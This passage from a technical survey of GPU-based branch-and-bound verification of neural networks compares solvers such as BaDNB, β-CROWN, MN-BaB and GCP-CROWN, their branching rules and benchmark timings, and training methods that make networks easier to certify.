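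| Active Set, 100 iterations | 415 s | 163 s | 200 s |
| Active Set, 600 iterations | 360 s | 181 s | 148 s |
| Active Set, 1,650 iterations | 463 s | 286 s | 251 s |
| Saddle Point, 1,000 iterations | 382 s | 417 s | 541 s |
| Saddle Point, 4,000 iterations | 435 s | 403 s | 483 s |

Running Active Set for 600 iterations helped on two of the three networks, but running it for 1,650 iterations took longer than running it for 100 iterations on all three. Saddle Point was competitive only on the base network. It is mainly useful when memory is limited, which can happen in branch and bound because every subproblem in a batch needs its own set of inequalities.

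Extra tightness therefore helps when splits make slow progress and the solver stops well before convergence. The test properties favor the tighter relaxation because Lu and Kumar chose each ε to make verification difficult for a Planet-based verifier. A typical set would contain more easy properties, where the gain would be smaller. The baselines date from 2020 or earlier, so these results don't show whether Active Set would still save time compared with the much faster bound propagation in later verifiers.

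### Other ways past the barrier

Relaxing each ReLU together with its inputs does not capture how ReLUs in the same layer depend on one another. With x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the relaxation allows any h from 0 to 0.5, so two identical ReLUs could take different values, as in the TwinStream networks on which BaBSR had performed poorly. Multi-neuron relaxations address this with inequalities that involve several ReLUs.

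In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues compared the two approaches without branching. They rewrote Anderson's relaxation without δ and added the resulting inequalities to a linear program. The table shows how many of the first 1,000 images in each test set each method proved robust, with published figures for kPoly, a multi-neuron method. The last column gives the number of images for which an attack failed, which is the most any verifier could prove robust.

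| Network | Planet | With added inequalities | kPoly | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 layers of 100 | 201 | 429 | 441 | 842 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 200 | 307 | 528 | 506 | 911 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 242 | 436 | 347 | 746 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 743 | 771 | 736 | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 373 | 398 | 399 | 482 |

Neither approach was consistently better, and both left many images undecided. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two, since they remove different errors. Runtime remains the main obstacle for multi-neuron methods. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes the overhead as significant and proposes applying these methods to only a small, selected group of neurons.

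Semidefinite relaxations write each ReLU as a quadratic equation and optimize over a matrix that represents products of pairs of values, so they can capture interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that they are sometimes tighter than Planet but can also be looser, for example when a layer has only one neuron. Scaling them up is still a research problem. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (2026) is a recent attempt to do this for large datasets with many classes.

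## BaDNB: the assembled GPU verifier and its released code

Active Set uses a tighter relaxation, which makes each subproblem take longer to solve. In the 2021 paper on Lagrangian decomposition, De Palma and colleagues instead kept the ordinary Planet relaxation and redesigned the search around it. The resulting verifier, BaDNB (Branch and Dual Network Bound), computes its bounds with the proximal solver, uses a new branching rule called Filtered Smart Branching, and updates intermediate bounds far less often than BaBSR.

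### One round of the search

BaDNB works on a batch of subproblems at a time. Batches in the paper's experiments held between 100 and 1,600. Each round has five steps:

1. Take the subproblems with the lowest lower bounds off the list.
2. Choose a ReLU to split in each one, which doubles the size of the batch.
3. Run the proximal solver on all the halves at once, starting each from its parent's multipliers.
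4. Run the real network on the last input the solver reached for each half, in case it is a counterexample.
5. Discard the halves with positive lower bounds and return the others to the list.

Starting from the parent's multipliers works well because a half differs from its parent in only one ReLU. With the same multipliers, the solver minimizes the same function over a smaller set of points, so the half begins with a bound at least as high as its parent's.

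After splitting a ReLU, BaBSR updated the intermediate bounds of all later layers, which can add thousands of bound computations per subproblem in a medium-sized convolutional network. These updates took little time compared with solving a linear program, but they became a large part of the total time once a GPU could bound hundreds of subproblems together. BaDNB therefore computes intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, with CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method.

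BaDNB also decides how long to run the solver. More iterations always help, but each one helps less than the one before. The same is true of splits, which tend to raise the bound less and less as the search goes deeper. BaDNB keeps a moving average i of the rise in the lower bound from parent to half. It switches to a larger number of iterations when

i < (L′ − L)·t/t′,

where L and L′ are the bounds that the current and the larger number of iterations give on a test subproblem, and t and t′ are the times they take. Suppose the larger number raises the test bound by 0.02 and takes twice as long. The right-hand side is then 0.01, so BaDNB switches once a typical split raises the bound by less than 0.01.

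### Filtered Smart Branching

BaBSR predicts how much a split would raise the bound in each half and scores the ReLU by the absolute value of the smaller rise. Filtered Smart Branching uses a similar score only to draw up a shortlist, then tests the shortlist with actual bounds:

1. Compute two scores for every ambiguous ReLU in one backward pass. One is a changed version of BaBSR's score, and the other is BaBSR's backup score, g·max(λ, 0).
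2. In each layer, shortlist the ReLU with the highest changed score and the ReLU with the highest backup score. These may be the same ReLU, so a layer has at most two candidates.
3. Compute a fast lower bound for both halves of each candidate split, using the better of CROWN and Wong–Kolter.
4. Choose the candidate whose weaker half has the highest bound.

The smallest of OVAL's three CIFAR-10 networks has three layers of ReLUs, so there are at most six candidates, which give 12 halves to bound. Strong branching would have to bound about 2,600.

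The new score replaces a maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum. De Palma and colleagues say this favours splits that improve both halves. With the signs as printed, it does the opposite, because the new score equals the larger of the rises predicted for the two halves, whereas BaBSR used the smaller.

The change could still help because the smaller rise can be negative, and taking its absolute value then turns a predicted loss into a high score. The larger rise can't be negative, because a weighted average of the two rises equals g·max(λ, 0), which is never below zero. The shifted version of the example network, in which the input runs from 0 to 2, shows the difference.

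| ReLU | Predicted rise if inactive | Predicted rise if active | BaBSR's score | Changed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

BaBSR makes the poor split on a, while the changed score selects b.

The preference for splits that help both halves comes from the last step, which ranks candidates by their weaker half. In the example network, both scores pick b, so it is the only candidate. If a were also on the shortlist, its halves would both have fast bounds of −0.75, while those of b would have −0.25 and 0.25. The weaker half of b has the better bound, so b would still be chosen.

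To extend the method beyond ReLUs to sigmoid or tanh activations, a verifier can split the function's input range into intervals and adapt the scores and fast bounds accordingly.

### Testing the bounding methods

De Palma and colleagues changed one part of BaBSR at a time and measured the effect. They used the same 300 properties and one-hour limit as in the Active Set tests, and counted each timeout as one hour in the averages. In the first test, every method used BaBSR's branching rule.

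| Bounding method | Base (3,172 ReLUs) | Wide (6,244) | Deep (6,756) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, six CPU cores | 1,352 s, 25% timeouts | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Bound propagation (CROWN and Wong–Kolter) | 2,418 s, 66% | 3,043 s, 84% | 2,055 s, 53% |
| DeepMind's 2018 dual | 813 s, 20% | 639 s, 13% | 257 s, 4% |
| Decomposition, supergradient | 776 s, 19% | 562 s, 12% | 229 s, 3% |
| Decomposition, proximal | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |

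The dual solvers were clearly faster than both Gurobi and bound propagation. They differed much less from one another in speed, and on the base network supergradient ascent was slightly faster than the proximal method.

Bound propagation did so badly because its looser bounds led to many more subproblems, and it saved little time on each. On the base network, Gurobi bounded an average of 7,000 subproblems per property, the proximal solver 166,000 and bound propagation 726,000. Dividing the average times by these counts gives roughly 193, 4.9 and 3.3 milliseconds per subproblem. Used alone, CROWN had been about a thousand times as fast as the iterative solvers. Within this search, it took only a third less time per subproblem than the proximal solver, probably because every method also had to update intermediate bounds and choose splits.

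This result applies to bounds from a single backward pass. It doesn't rule out methods that improve a propagated bound over several passes, as later verifiers do.

### A hand-designed rule against the graph network

In the next test, De Palma and colleagues kept the proximal solver as the bounding method and varied the branching rule. They retrained Lu and Kumar's graph neural network with that solver but left out its online learning, which they thought had made little difference.

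| Branching rule | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 823 s, 147,000 subproblems | 524 s, 67,000 | 234 s, 15,400 |
| Changed score, no fast bounds | 704 s, 126,000 | 300 s, 38,000 | 256 s, 13,600 |
| Graph neural network | 634 s, 93,000 | 275 s, 25,000 | 88 s, 4,000 |
| Filtered Smart Branching | 546 s, 85,000 | 247 s, 20,000 | 32 s, 1,700 |

On the wide network, most of the improvement over BaBSR came from the changed score. On the deep network, that score alone made verification slower because it chose more splits in early layers, which meant more intermediate bounds to update. The whole gain there came from testing the shortlist with fast bounds.

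Filtered Smart Branching beat the graph network by 14% on the base network, 10% on the wide one and 63% on the deep one. The graph network ran without online learning, which might have closed the first two gaps, since it had reduced Lu and Kumar's average times by 13% to 23% on the base network and 8% on the wide one. It had saved only 4% on the deep network, so its absence can't explain the 63% gap.

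A verifier that computes bounds quickly on a GPU can therefore test a few promising splits directly, without a trained model to predict the outcome. Learning may still help with branching, since the graph network beat both scores that a verifier can compute in one backward pass, and using it to choose the shortlist was not tested. The results also cover only three networks, all trained with the same method on the same dataset.

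### Fixing the intermediate bounds

The third test kept the proximal solver and Filtered Smart Branching and changed only the intermediate bounds.

| Intermediate bounds | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 527 s, 95,000 subproblems | 246 s, 21,000 | 31 s, 1,704 |
| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, after every split | 385 s, 57,000 | 248 s, 16,000 | 18 s, 490 |
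| CROWN and Wong–Kolter, before the first split only | 329 s, 97,000 | 230 s, 44,000 | 11 s, 534 |

Replacing interval arithmetic with CROWN reduced the number of subproblems on every network. Fixing the bounds at the start then increased the number, by a factor of 2.8 on the wide network, but the average time still fell because each subproblem took much less work.

This reverses the group's advice from 2018, when recomputing the bounds after every split seemed to account for much of the improvement over Planet. The aircraft networks in those tests had only 300 ReLUs. Fixing the intermediate bounds also makes the branching rule more important, because recomputing them can no longer make up for a poor split.

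The last component added to BaDNB lets the verifier adjust the number of solver iterations. With it, average times fell from 329 to 309 seconds on the base network, from 230 to 166 on the wide one and from 11.4 to 10.5 on the deep one. The time on the wide network fell by 28%, which makes the verifier about 40% faster, though De Palma and colleagues call the gain a 40% reduction.

### The comparison with other verifiers

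The complete system then went up against ERAN, a mixed-integer solver and two versions of BaBSR.

| | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% timeouts | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 809 s, 20% | 499 s, 10% | 207 s, 3% |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s, 25% | 1,237 s, 17% | 783 s, 7% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 2,582 s, 57% | 1,703 s, 38% | 1,831 s, 25% |
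| ERAN | 806 s, 5% | 632 s, 9% | 546 s, 0% |

The paper's abstract says BaDNB cuts average verification times "by factors up to 50". That figure matches the comparison with ERAN on the deep network, where ERAN took 546 seconds and BaDNB took 10.5. BaDNB was 2.6 times as fast as ERAN on the base network and 3.8 times as fast on the wide network, though ERAN left slightly fewer properties unsolved on the base network. ERAN ran on 14 CPU cores, while BaDNB ran on a GPU.

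BaBSR with the proximal solver is a fairer baseline for the new design, because it ran on the same GPU. BaDNB was 2.6, 3.0 and 20 times as fast as this baseline on the three networks. On the deep network, most of the speedup came from better branching, which reduced the time from 234 to 32 seconds. The tighter relaxation in Active Set had made little difference on that network.

De Palma and colleagues also tested two larger networks trained with COLT, a method by Balunovic and Vechev. The first has 82 properties at ε = 2/255, and the second has 56 at ε = 8/255. Their layer sizes imply about 49,400 ReLUs for the first and 16,600 for the second, though the paper swaps these totals. Each property covers all nine wrong labels rather than just one.

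| | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 211 s, 5% timeouts | 667 s, 14% |
| BaBSR with the proximal solver | 842 s, 22% | 1,249 s, 34% |
| VeriNet | 846 s, 23% | 1,225 s, 34% |
| nnenum | 1,081 s, 29% | 1,431 s, 39% |
| ERAN | 1,137 s, 28% | 1,542 s, 41% |
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,314 s, 26% | 1,461 s, 36% |
| Mixed-integer solver | 1,353 s, 26% | 1,611 s, 38% |

VeriNet, a branch-and-bound verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, was the strongest outside competitor. However, the average times for VeriNet, nnenum and ERAN are misleading, because these tools ran with a five-minute limit in the 2020 verification competition but each of their timeouts counts as an hour here. For VeriNet at ε = 2/255, the 19 timeouts account for 834 seconds of the 846-second average.

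BaDNB would still have won at that value of ε under the shorter limit. It solved 78 properties in about 2,900 seconds total, so at most nine can have taken longer than five minutes. That leaves at least 69 solved within five minutes, compared with 63 for VeriNet. For ε = 8/255, the averages are not enough to determine which tool would have come first.

### The oval-bab package

OVAL released the verifier as a PyTorch package named oval-bab. It can run a complete branch-and-bound search or just compute bounds. It also lets users combine fast solvers with tight ones in one search, as in the group's work on stratified bounding.

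The package includes most of the methods covered so far:

- For quick bounds, it has interval arithmetic, CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method.
- For the Planet relaxation, it has Lagrangian decomposition, DeepMind's 2018 dual, Gurobi and β-CROWN, a method from another group that optimizes propagated bounds.
- For the tighter relaxation by Anderson and colleagues, it has Active Set, Saddle Point and a cutting-plane solver based on Gurobi.
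- For branching, it has input splitting, BaBSR's rule and Filtered Smart Branching.

A gradient attack with momentum searches for counterexamples. The package leaves out the graph networks used for branching and attacks. Gurobi is optional, and OVAL notes that the dual solvers outperform it on networks with more than about 1,000 neurons.

A user can supply a network as an ONNX file, a common format for exchanging trained models, or as a list of PyTorch layers. The network must be a single chain in which fully connected or convolutional layers alternate with ReLUs. Between these layers, the network may add constants, multiply by constants or reshape the data, but before the first layer it may multiply only by positive numbers. Skip connections, which carry a value past one or more layers, and sigmoids don't fit this form. The theory of the canonical form covers max-pooling, but a user would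 have to rewrite max-pooling layers with ReLUs before supplying the network.

A ready-made script checks robustness around an image. For other properties, the user has to edit the script and express the property in canonical form, or supply a file in vnnlib, the format the verification competition uses. The installation instructions assume Python 3.7, an old version.

Researchers still build on the code. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) uses it to bound up to 2,000 subproblems at a time, again computing intermediate bounds only before the first split. The modified version passes a subproblem to a mixed-integer solver once few enough ambiguous ReLUs remain. This makes sense because such solvers had outperformed BaBSR on the smallest networks.

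### Training networks that are easier to verify

Better verifiers alone don't make every network verifiable. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against adversarial attacks. The network classified 88.2% of the test images correctly, and still classified 73.3% correctly under a strong collection of attacks at ε = 2/255. But with up to 600 seconds per image, the OVAL framework proved only 1.2% of the first 500 images robust.

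A developer can instead train the network with the verifier in mind. One method computes the training loss from interval bounds instead of ordinary outputs, so the network learns to have good bounds. The resulting networks are easy to verify but less accurate. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a compromise called IBP-R, designed for networks that a branch-and-bound verifier will check afterwards.

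IBP-R trains against attacks that may change each pixel by 1.6 to 2.1 times the ε the verifier later uses. This should leave a margin, and properties with a wide margin are easier to prove. The training loss also penalizes the total area of the Planet triangles. A triangle with limits l and u has area −lu/2, so in the example network the triangle for a has area 0.5 and the one for b has area 0.375. Shrinking the triangles tightens the relaxation, and a ReLU that is no longer ambiguous adds nothing to the penalty. IBP-R computes l and u with interval arithmetic, which adds little computation.

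At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, IBP-R matched COLT, then the best method for ReLU networks and small perturbations. IBP-R's networks classified 78.2% of test images correctly, and the verifier proved 62.0% robust, compared with 78.4% and 61.9% for COLT. Training took 2.6 hours, compared with 8.5 for COLT on the same kind of GPU. At ε = 8/255, IBP-R did worse than training on interval bounds, with 27.9% of images proved robust compared with a published 34.4%, though that result came from a much larger network.

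For these tests, De Palma and colleagues used β-CROWN for bounding and a new branching rule, Upper Planet Bias. The rule uses BaBSR's backup score, g·max(λ, 0), but takes the multiplier λ from the bound the verifier has just optimized. It needs only one backward pass and no fast bounds for candidate splits. On the IBP-R network for ε = 2/255, verification took an average of 113 seconds with this rule, 128 with Filtered Smart Branching and 216 with BaBSR's score. For ε = 8/255, the times were closer, at 237, 243 and 304 seconds. Testing a shortlist of splits, as Filtered Smart Branching does, may therefore add little when the multipliers are already good.

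Later training methods have overtaken IBP-R. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, mixed the results of an attack with interval bounds. In their method CC-IBP, the loss uses

(1 − α)·(margin under attack) + α·(interval lower bound on the margin).

In the example network, the smallest output an attack can find is 0.25 and the interval bound is −0.75. With α = 0.1, the loss would use 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15. Raising α makes a network easier to verify but usually less accurate. De Palma and colleagues estimated the true worst case with branch and bound, and found that the α whose loss came closest to it didn't always give the best network.

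The newest method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher network to CC-IBP. The teacher is trained only against attacks, and the student learns to match the activations just before the teacher's last layer. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, all from De Palma's 2026 experiments with the same seven-layer architecture.

| Training method | Correctly classified | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| IBP-R (2022) | 79.6% | 60.8% |
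| CC-IBP (2023) | 79.8% | 63.5% |
| CC-Dist (2026) | 81.6% | 64.4% |

CC-Dist's student is therefore far easier to verify than its teacher, but nearly seven percentage points less accurate. At ε = 8/255, only 35.1% of inputs are proved robust, and 55.2% are classified correctly. SortNet, a network built from sorting operations instead of ReLUs, had already reached 40.4% and 54.8% in published results. The ReLU networks in the 2026 experiments were still verified with OVAL's branch-and-bound code, but their bounds were computed with α,β-CROWN's methods.

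## α,β-CROWN and later GPU verifiers

In OVAL's tests for BaDNB, bound propagation in a single backward pass did much worse than the dual solvers. Researchers at Northeastern University, UCLA, Columbia and Carnegie Mellon made bound propagation adjustable, so a verifier can improve a bound over several passes. Their first method, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the lines that enclose each ReLU. The second, β-CROWN, adds a multiplier for each ReLU split. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines them, and much of the later work on GPU verification extends it.

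### Adjustable slopes

For an ambiguous ReLU with input z and output h, CROWN uses the lower bound h ≥ αz. It sets the slope α to 0 or 1 by a fixed rule, but any value in between also gives a valid bound. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) treats every α as a variable and improves it by gradient ascent.

Take the example network again, y = a − 2b + 0.25, with a = max(x, 0), b = max(x − 0.5, 0) and x between −1 and 1. The slope α for a does the same job as the multiplier t in the earlier example of learned bounds, so

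y ≥ (α − 0.5)x − 0.25.

Gradient ascent moves α from CROWN's choice of 1 to 0.5, which raises the bound from −0.75 to −0.25, the best bound the Planet relaxation allows. Salman and colleagues had already shown that slopes like α correspond to multipliers in the dual of the Planet linear program.

Adjusting the slopes can also tighten intermediate bounds, which a linear program has to take as fixed. Suppose a second layer contains the ReLU max(a − x/2, 0). Its input equals |x|/2, which is never negative. With α = 1, propagation gives a lower limit of −0.5, so the ReLU counts as ambiguous. With α = 0.5, the limit is 0, so the ReLU is always active and needs no triangle. α-CROWN can therefore get a better bound than a linear program built on CROWN's original intermediate bounds.

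Xu and colleagues built a complete verifier around this method. It chooses splits with BaBSR's score and bounds 200 or 400 subproblems at a time. It takes 100 gradient steps on the original problem and at most 10 on each later subproblem. They tested it on the CIFAR-10 properties of Lu and Kumar, with a one-hour limit. The table gives average times in seconds, and every method in it uses BaBSR's score.

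| | Base, easy | Base, medium | Base, hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Fixed slopes, in batches | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
| Adjustable slopes, one split at a time | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Adjustable slopes, in batches | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |
| Lagrangian decomposition | 16 | 52 | 628 | 511 | 230 |

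With fixed slopes, propagation on a GPU was slower than linear programs on a CPU, which agrees with OVAL's result. Adjusting the slopes made propagation faster than the linear programs, and batching then sped up the verifier by a further factor of two to nine. α-CROWN's lead over Lagrangian decomposition was much smaller. The two methods were about equal on the hard properties, and α-CROWN was clearly ahead only on the wide and deep networks.

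### What bound propagation loses after a split

When a verifier splits a ReLU with input z, a linear program gains the constraint z ≥ 0 in one half and z ≤ 0 in the other. Bound propagation replaces the ReLU with a straight line but cannot use the constraint itself.

In the example network, splitting on a worsens α-CROWN's bound from −0.25 to −0.75 because the split fixes the slope for a at 0 or 1. Where a is inactive, a = 0 and y ≥ −x/2 − 0.25. The linear program has the constraint x ≤ 0, so its bound is −0.25. Propagation minimizes over the whole range of x and gets −0.75, at x = 1. Where a is active, propagation minimizes x/2 − 0.25 and again gets −0.75, at x = −1.

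Splitting on b as well does not rescue the proof:

| a | b | Output after both splits | Inputs that belong to the subproblem | Bound from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0.25 | −1 to 0 | 0.25 |
| active | active | 1.25 − x | 0.5 to 1 | 0.25 |
| active | inactive | x + 0.25 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.75 |
| inactive | active | 1.25 − 2x | none | −0.75 |

Two subproblems still have negative bounds, and no ReLU is left to split. So the verifier cannot prove this true property if it starts by splitting on a, although splitting on b alone would have proved it. Xu and colleagues use a similar network with two ReLUs to prove that branch and bound with α-CROWN alone is incomplete.

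They address this by calling a linear-programming solver when the list of open subproblems reaches 12,000. They also state a theorem that the search is complete as long as linear programs remove the impossible subproblems, such as the one in the last row. The third row is a counterexample. Its subproblem is possible, since it contains the inputs from 0 to 0.5, and its true minimum is 0.25, but propagation still gives −0.75. Their program avoids this error in practice because it also uses the linear programs to compute bounds.

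### Where the β term enters

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) restores the missing constraint with a multiplier β ≥ 0 for each split. In the active half z is never negative, so subtracting βz cannot raise the function being minimized there. The new minimum over the whole input range is therefore a valid lower bound for that half. Adding βz has the same effect in the inactive half, where z is never positive.

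The change to CROWN is small. As the backward pass goes through a ReLU, it turns the weight w on the output h into a weight on the input z. For a split ReLU, the new weight is

w − β if the ReLU is active,  
β if the ReLU is inactive.

The pass then carries this weight back through the earlier layers as usual. Setting every β to zero gives ordinary CROWN.

In the example, after a split on a, the bounds become:

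| Half | Function of x | Bound with β = 0 | Bound with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a inactive | (β − 0.5)x − 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| a active | (0.5 − β)x − 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

Both bounds now match the linear program's. A further split on b finishes the proof. Where a is active and b inactive, the function is (1 − β)x + 0.25, and β = 1 gives 0.25. Where a is inactive and b active, each split has its own multiplier, and the function is

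(βₐ − β_b − 2)x + 1.25 + 0.5β_b.

Setting βₐ = β_b + 2 removes x and leaves a bound of 1.25 + 0.5β_b, which grows without limit as β_b grows. This is how β-CROWN detects an impossible subproblem. The verifier discards the subproblem as soon as the bound is positive.

Wang and colleagues prove that when intermediate bounds are fixed, β-CROWN's bound with the best α and β equals the minimum of the Planet linear program with its split constraints. Lagrangian decomposition has the same limit. It doesn't need β to handle splits, because it checks the corners of each ReLU's allowed region, and a split removes part of that region. In the example, the decomposition's old multipliers, (−0.5, 0.5), still give −0.25 after a split on a.

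β-CROWN was therefore a new solver for a relaxation that OVAL could already solve. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for preferring it. The decomposition typically needs hundreds of iterations to get close to the linear program's bound, whereas they run β-CROWN for 20. It also can't easily improve the intermediate bounds and the final bound together. In β-CROWN, every intermediate bound can have its own α and β values, though ReLUs in the same layer share them to keep the number manageable.

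In practice, the verifier uses this second advantage mainly at the start. Like BaDNB, it computes most intermediate bounds only once, before the first split, because updating them in every subproblem took too long. Wang and colleagues note that OVAL had observed something similar.

### β-CROWN against BaDNB

Wang and colleagues compared their verifier with BaDNB on OVAL's 300 CIFAR-10 properties, with a one-hour limit. Each cell gives the average time and the share of timeouts.

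| | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN, Filtered Smart Branching | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's score | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| BaDNB | 309 s, 7% | 166 s, 4% | 10.5 s, 0% |
| Active Set, BaBSR's score | 382 s, 7% | 166 s, 3% | 190 s, 2% |
| α-CROWN, BaBSR's score | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |

With the same branching rule as BaDNB, β-CROWN was on average 2.6, 2.1 and 1.8 times as fast on the three networks. These averages include timeouts, and the difference was larger on the properties each verifier solved. If every timeout counts as an hour, β-CROWN's three timeouts on the base network make up more than 90% of its total time there. The 97 properties it solved then average about 11 seconds each, compared with about 62 seconds for the 93 that BaDNB solved.

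β-CROWN did not win by searching less. On the base network it explored about 208,000 branches per property, and BaDNB explored about 38,000. Dividing time by branches gives roughly 0.6 milliseconds per branch for β-CROWN and 8 for BaDNB. On the wide network the gap in speed was even larger, at about 22 times.

Hardware may explain some of this. Wang and colleagues ran β-CROWN on an RTX 3090 GPU and copied the other verifiers' times from earlier publications. α-CROWN's tests used the older, slower GTX 1080 Ti, so the table exaggerates what β contributes. Both β-CROWN rows used the RTX 3090, and between them, replacing BaBSR's score with Filtered Smart Branching nearly halved the average time on the base network and cut it by a third on the wide one.

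The results also bear on whether OVAL's tighter relaxation was worth the extra computation. At least on the networks tested, many splits with a loose bound achieved more than a few very tight bounds. With the same branching rule, β-CROWN beat Active Set on all three networks, despite its looser relaxation. The gap was even wider against SDP-FO, a semidefinite verifier whose authors include Bunel and Kohli. On one MNIST network, SDP-FO proved 43.4% of images robust and took more than 20 hours per image, while β-CROWN proved 70.5% and took 21 seconds per image.

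### Constraints on several ReLUs at once

Splitting is less effective on networks with many more ambiguous ReLUs, because each split removes only a small part of the error. In 2022, two groups tightened the relaxation again, this time inside bound propagation.

Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, added multi-neuron constraints. Their verifier, MN-BaB, came from ETH Zurich. In the example network, b ≤ a/2 holds for every x between −1 and 1. The Planet relaxation violates it at x = 0, where its solution has a = 0 and b = 0.25. MN-BaB gives each such inequality a multiplier γ ≥ 0. With γ = 2, the function to minimize becomes

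a − 2b + 0.25 + 2(b − a/2) = 0.25,

which proves the property without a split. In a real network the verifier has to find useful inequalities first, and MN-BaB takes them from PRIMA, an earlier ETH method.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose which ReLU to split. For each constraint on a ReLU, it measures how strongly the constraint affects the bound by taking the constraint's multiplier times the ReLU's coefficient. The ReLU's score is the sum of these values. In the example, a scores 1 and b scores 2. A second rule divides the score by the estimated computation for the split. Splits in early layers need more computation because the verifier has to recompute the intermediate bounds of all later layers.

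Ferrari and colleagues tested each part of their method on 100 CIFAR-10 images with a residual network. With BaBSR's score, the constraints raised the number of images proved robust from 42 to 47. Replacing that score with the new one raised it to 51, and adjusting for computation raised it to 55, compared with 52 for β-CROWN. Filtered Smart Branching reached only 45, probably because its score and fast bounds don't account for the new constraints.

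The abstract reports gains of up to 28%, which matches a rise from 18 to 23 images on another residual network. On an older convolutional network, Ferrari and colleagues list 51.5% for MN-BaB and 50.3% for β-CROWN, but the revised β-CROWN paper gives 51.6% for its method. Multi-neuron constraints therefore help most clearly on the harder residual networks.

### Cutting planes

A cut tightens a mixed-integer program's relaxation without removing any of the program's solutions. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022), Zhang, Wang and colleagues noticed that general mixed-integer solvers could quickly solve some problems on which the best GPU verifiers timed out, sometimes without branching. This supports Lu and Kumar's suspicion that cuts helped Gurobi in their experiments.

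Earlier bound propagation couldn't use most of these cuts, because a cut may connect ReLUs in distant layers and often involves the binary variables δ, which the Planet relaxation leaves out. Zhang and colleagues' method, GCP-CROWN, accepts any linear inequality over the inputs, outputs and δ values of all the ReLUs. Each inequality has a multiplier, and when the backward pass reaches a layer the inequality involves, the multiplier changes the weights at that layer.

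The cuts come from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with branching turned off. It runs on the CPU while the GPU explores subproblems, so the two don't compete for hardware. GCP-CROWN was the first verifier to solve every property in oval20, a CIFAR-10 set that β-CROWN and BaDNB had only partly solved, averaging less than five seconds per property.

This arrangement needs a mixed-integer solver to find good cuts in a reasonable time, which is difficult for large networks. BICCOS, by Zhou and colleagues, removes this dependence by deriving cuts from subproblems the verifier has already discarded. These cuts are the shared clauses described earlier, and they worked on benchmarks too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

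### Splitting functions other than ReLU

Zero is the obvious place to split a ReLU's input range, because the function is exactly linear on each side. A sigmoid has no such point, so splitting its input range tightens the enclosing lines on each part but never removes the error completely. A search that splits functions like this may therefore not be complete.

GenBaB, the method in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, changes the branching step and keeps bound propagation for bounding. It chooses good splitting points for each type of function in advance and stores them in a table that the verifier looks up during the search. An earlier version, *CROWN BaB*, also generalizes the β term. If a split restricts a function's input to z ≤ p, the verifier can add β(z − p), which is never positive in that part. For a ReLU, p = 0 and the term is βz, as before.

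That version reports that BaBSR's score works poorly when applied directly to other functions, so GenBaB uses its own rule for choosing what to split. Its main result is that it can verify a wider range of networks. It handles sigmoid and tanh, as well as the multiplications inside LSTMs and vision transformers, and it has solved verification problems in power grid control.

Verifiers have also returned to input splitting for problems with few inputs, such as those in control engineering. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes a rule that halves the longest side of the input box, as OVAL's BaB did in 2018, and a "smart branching" rule that usually does better. The verifier bounds many of the resulting boxes at once on a GPU.

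### Bounding, search order and pruning in 2025 and 2026

A recent addition to α,β-CROWN recovers some of the benefit of recomputing intermediate bounds with much less computation. It uses the constraints from earlier splits to cut away parts of the input range that can't belong to a subproblem. In the example, it would shrink the half where a is inactive to x ≤ 0, which raises the bound as much as recomputing the intermediate bounds did. For networks that certify the stability of a control system, it can reduce both problem size and running time by more than 50%, according to the α,β-CROWN team's description in the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues.

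*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) replaces only the bounding step of α,β-CROWN, combining bound propagation with ideas from semidefinite relaxations. It optimizes its additional multipliers once, on the original problem, and keeps them fixed during the search. Its tests limit the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel. Even without branching, it proved more images robust than β-CROWN and BICCOS did with branching and 150 seconds per image. The SDP-FO comparison showed the opposite pattern, but for a different kind of perturbation.

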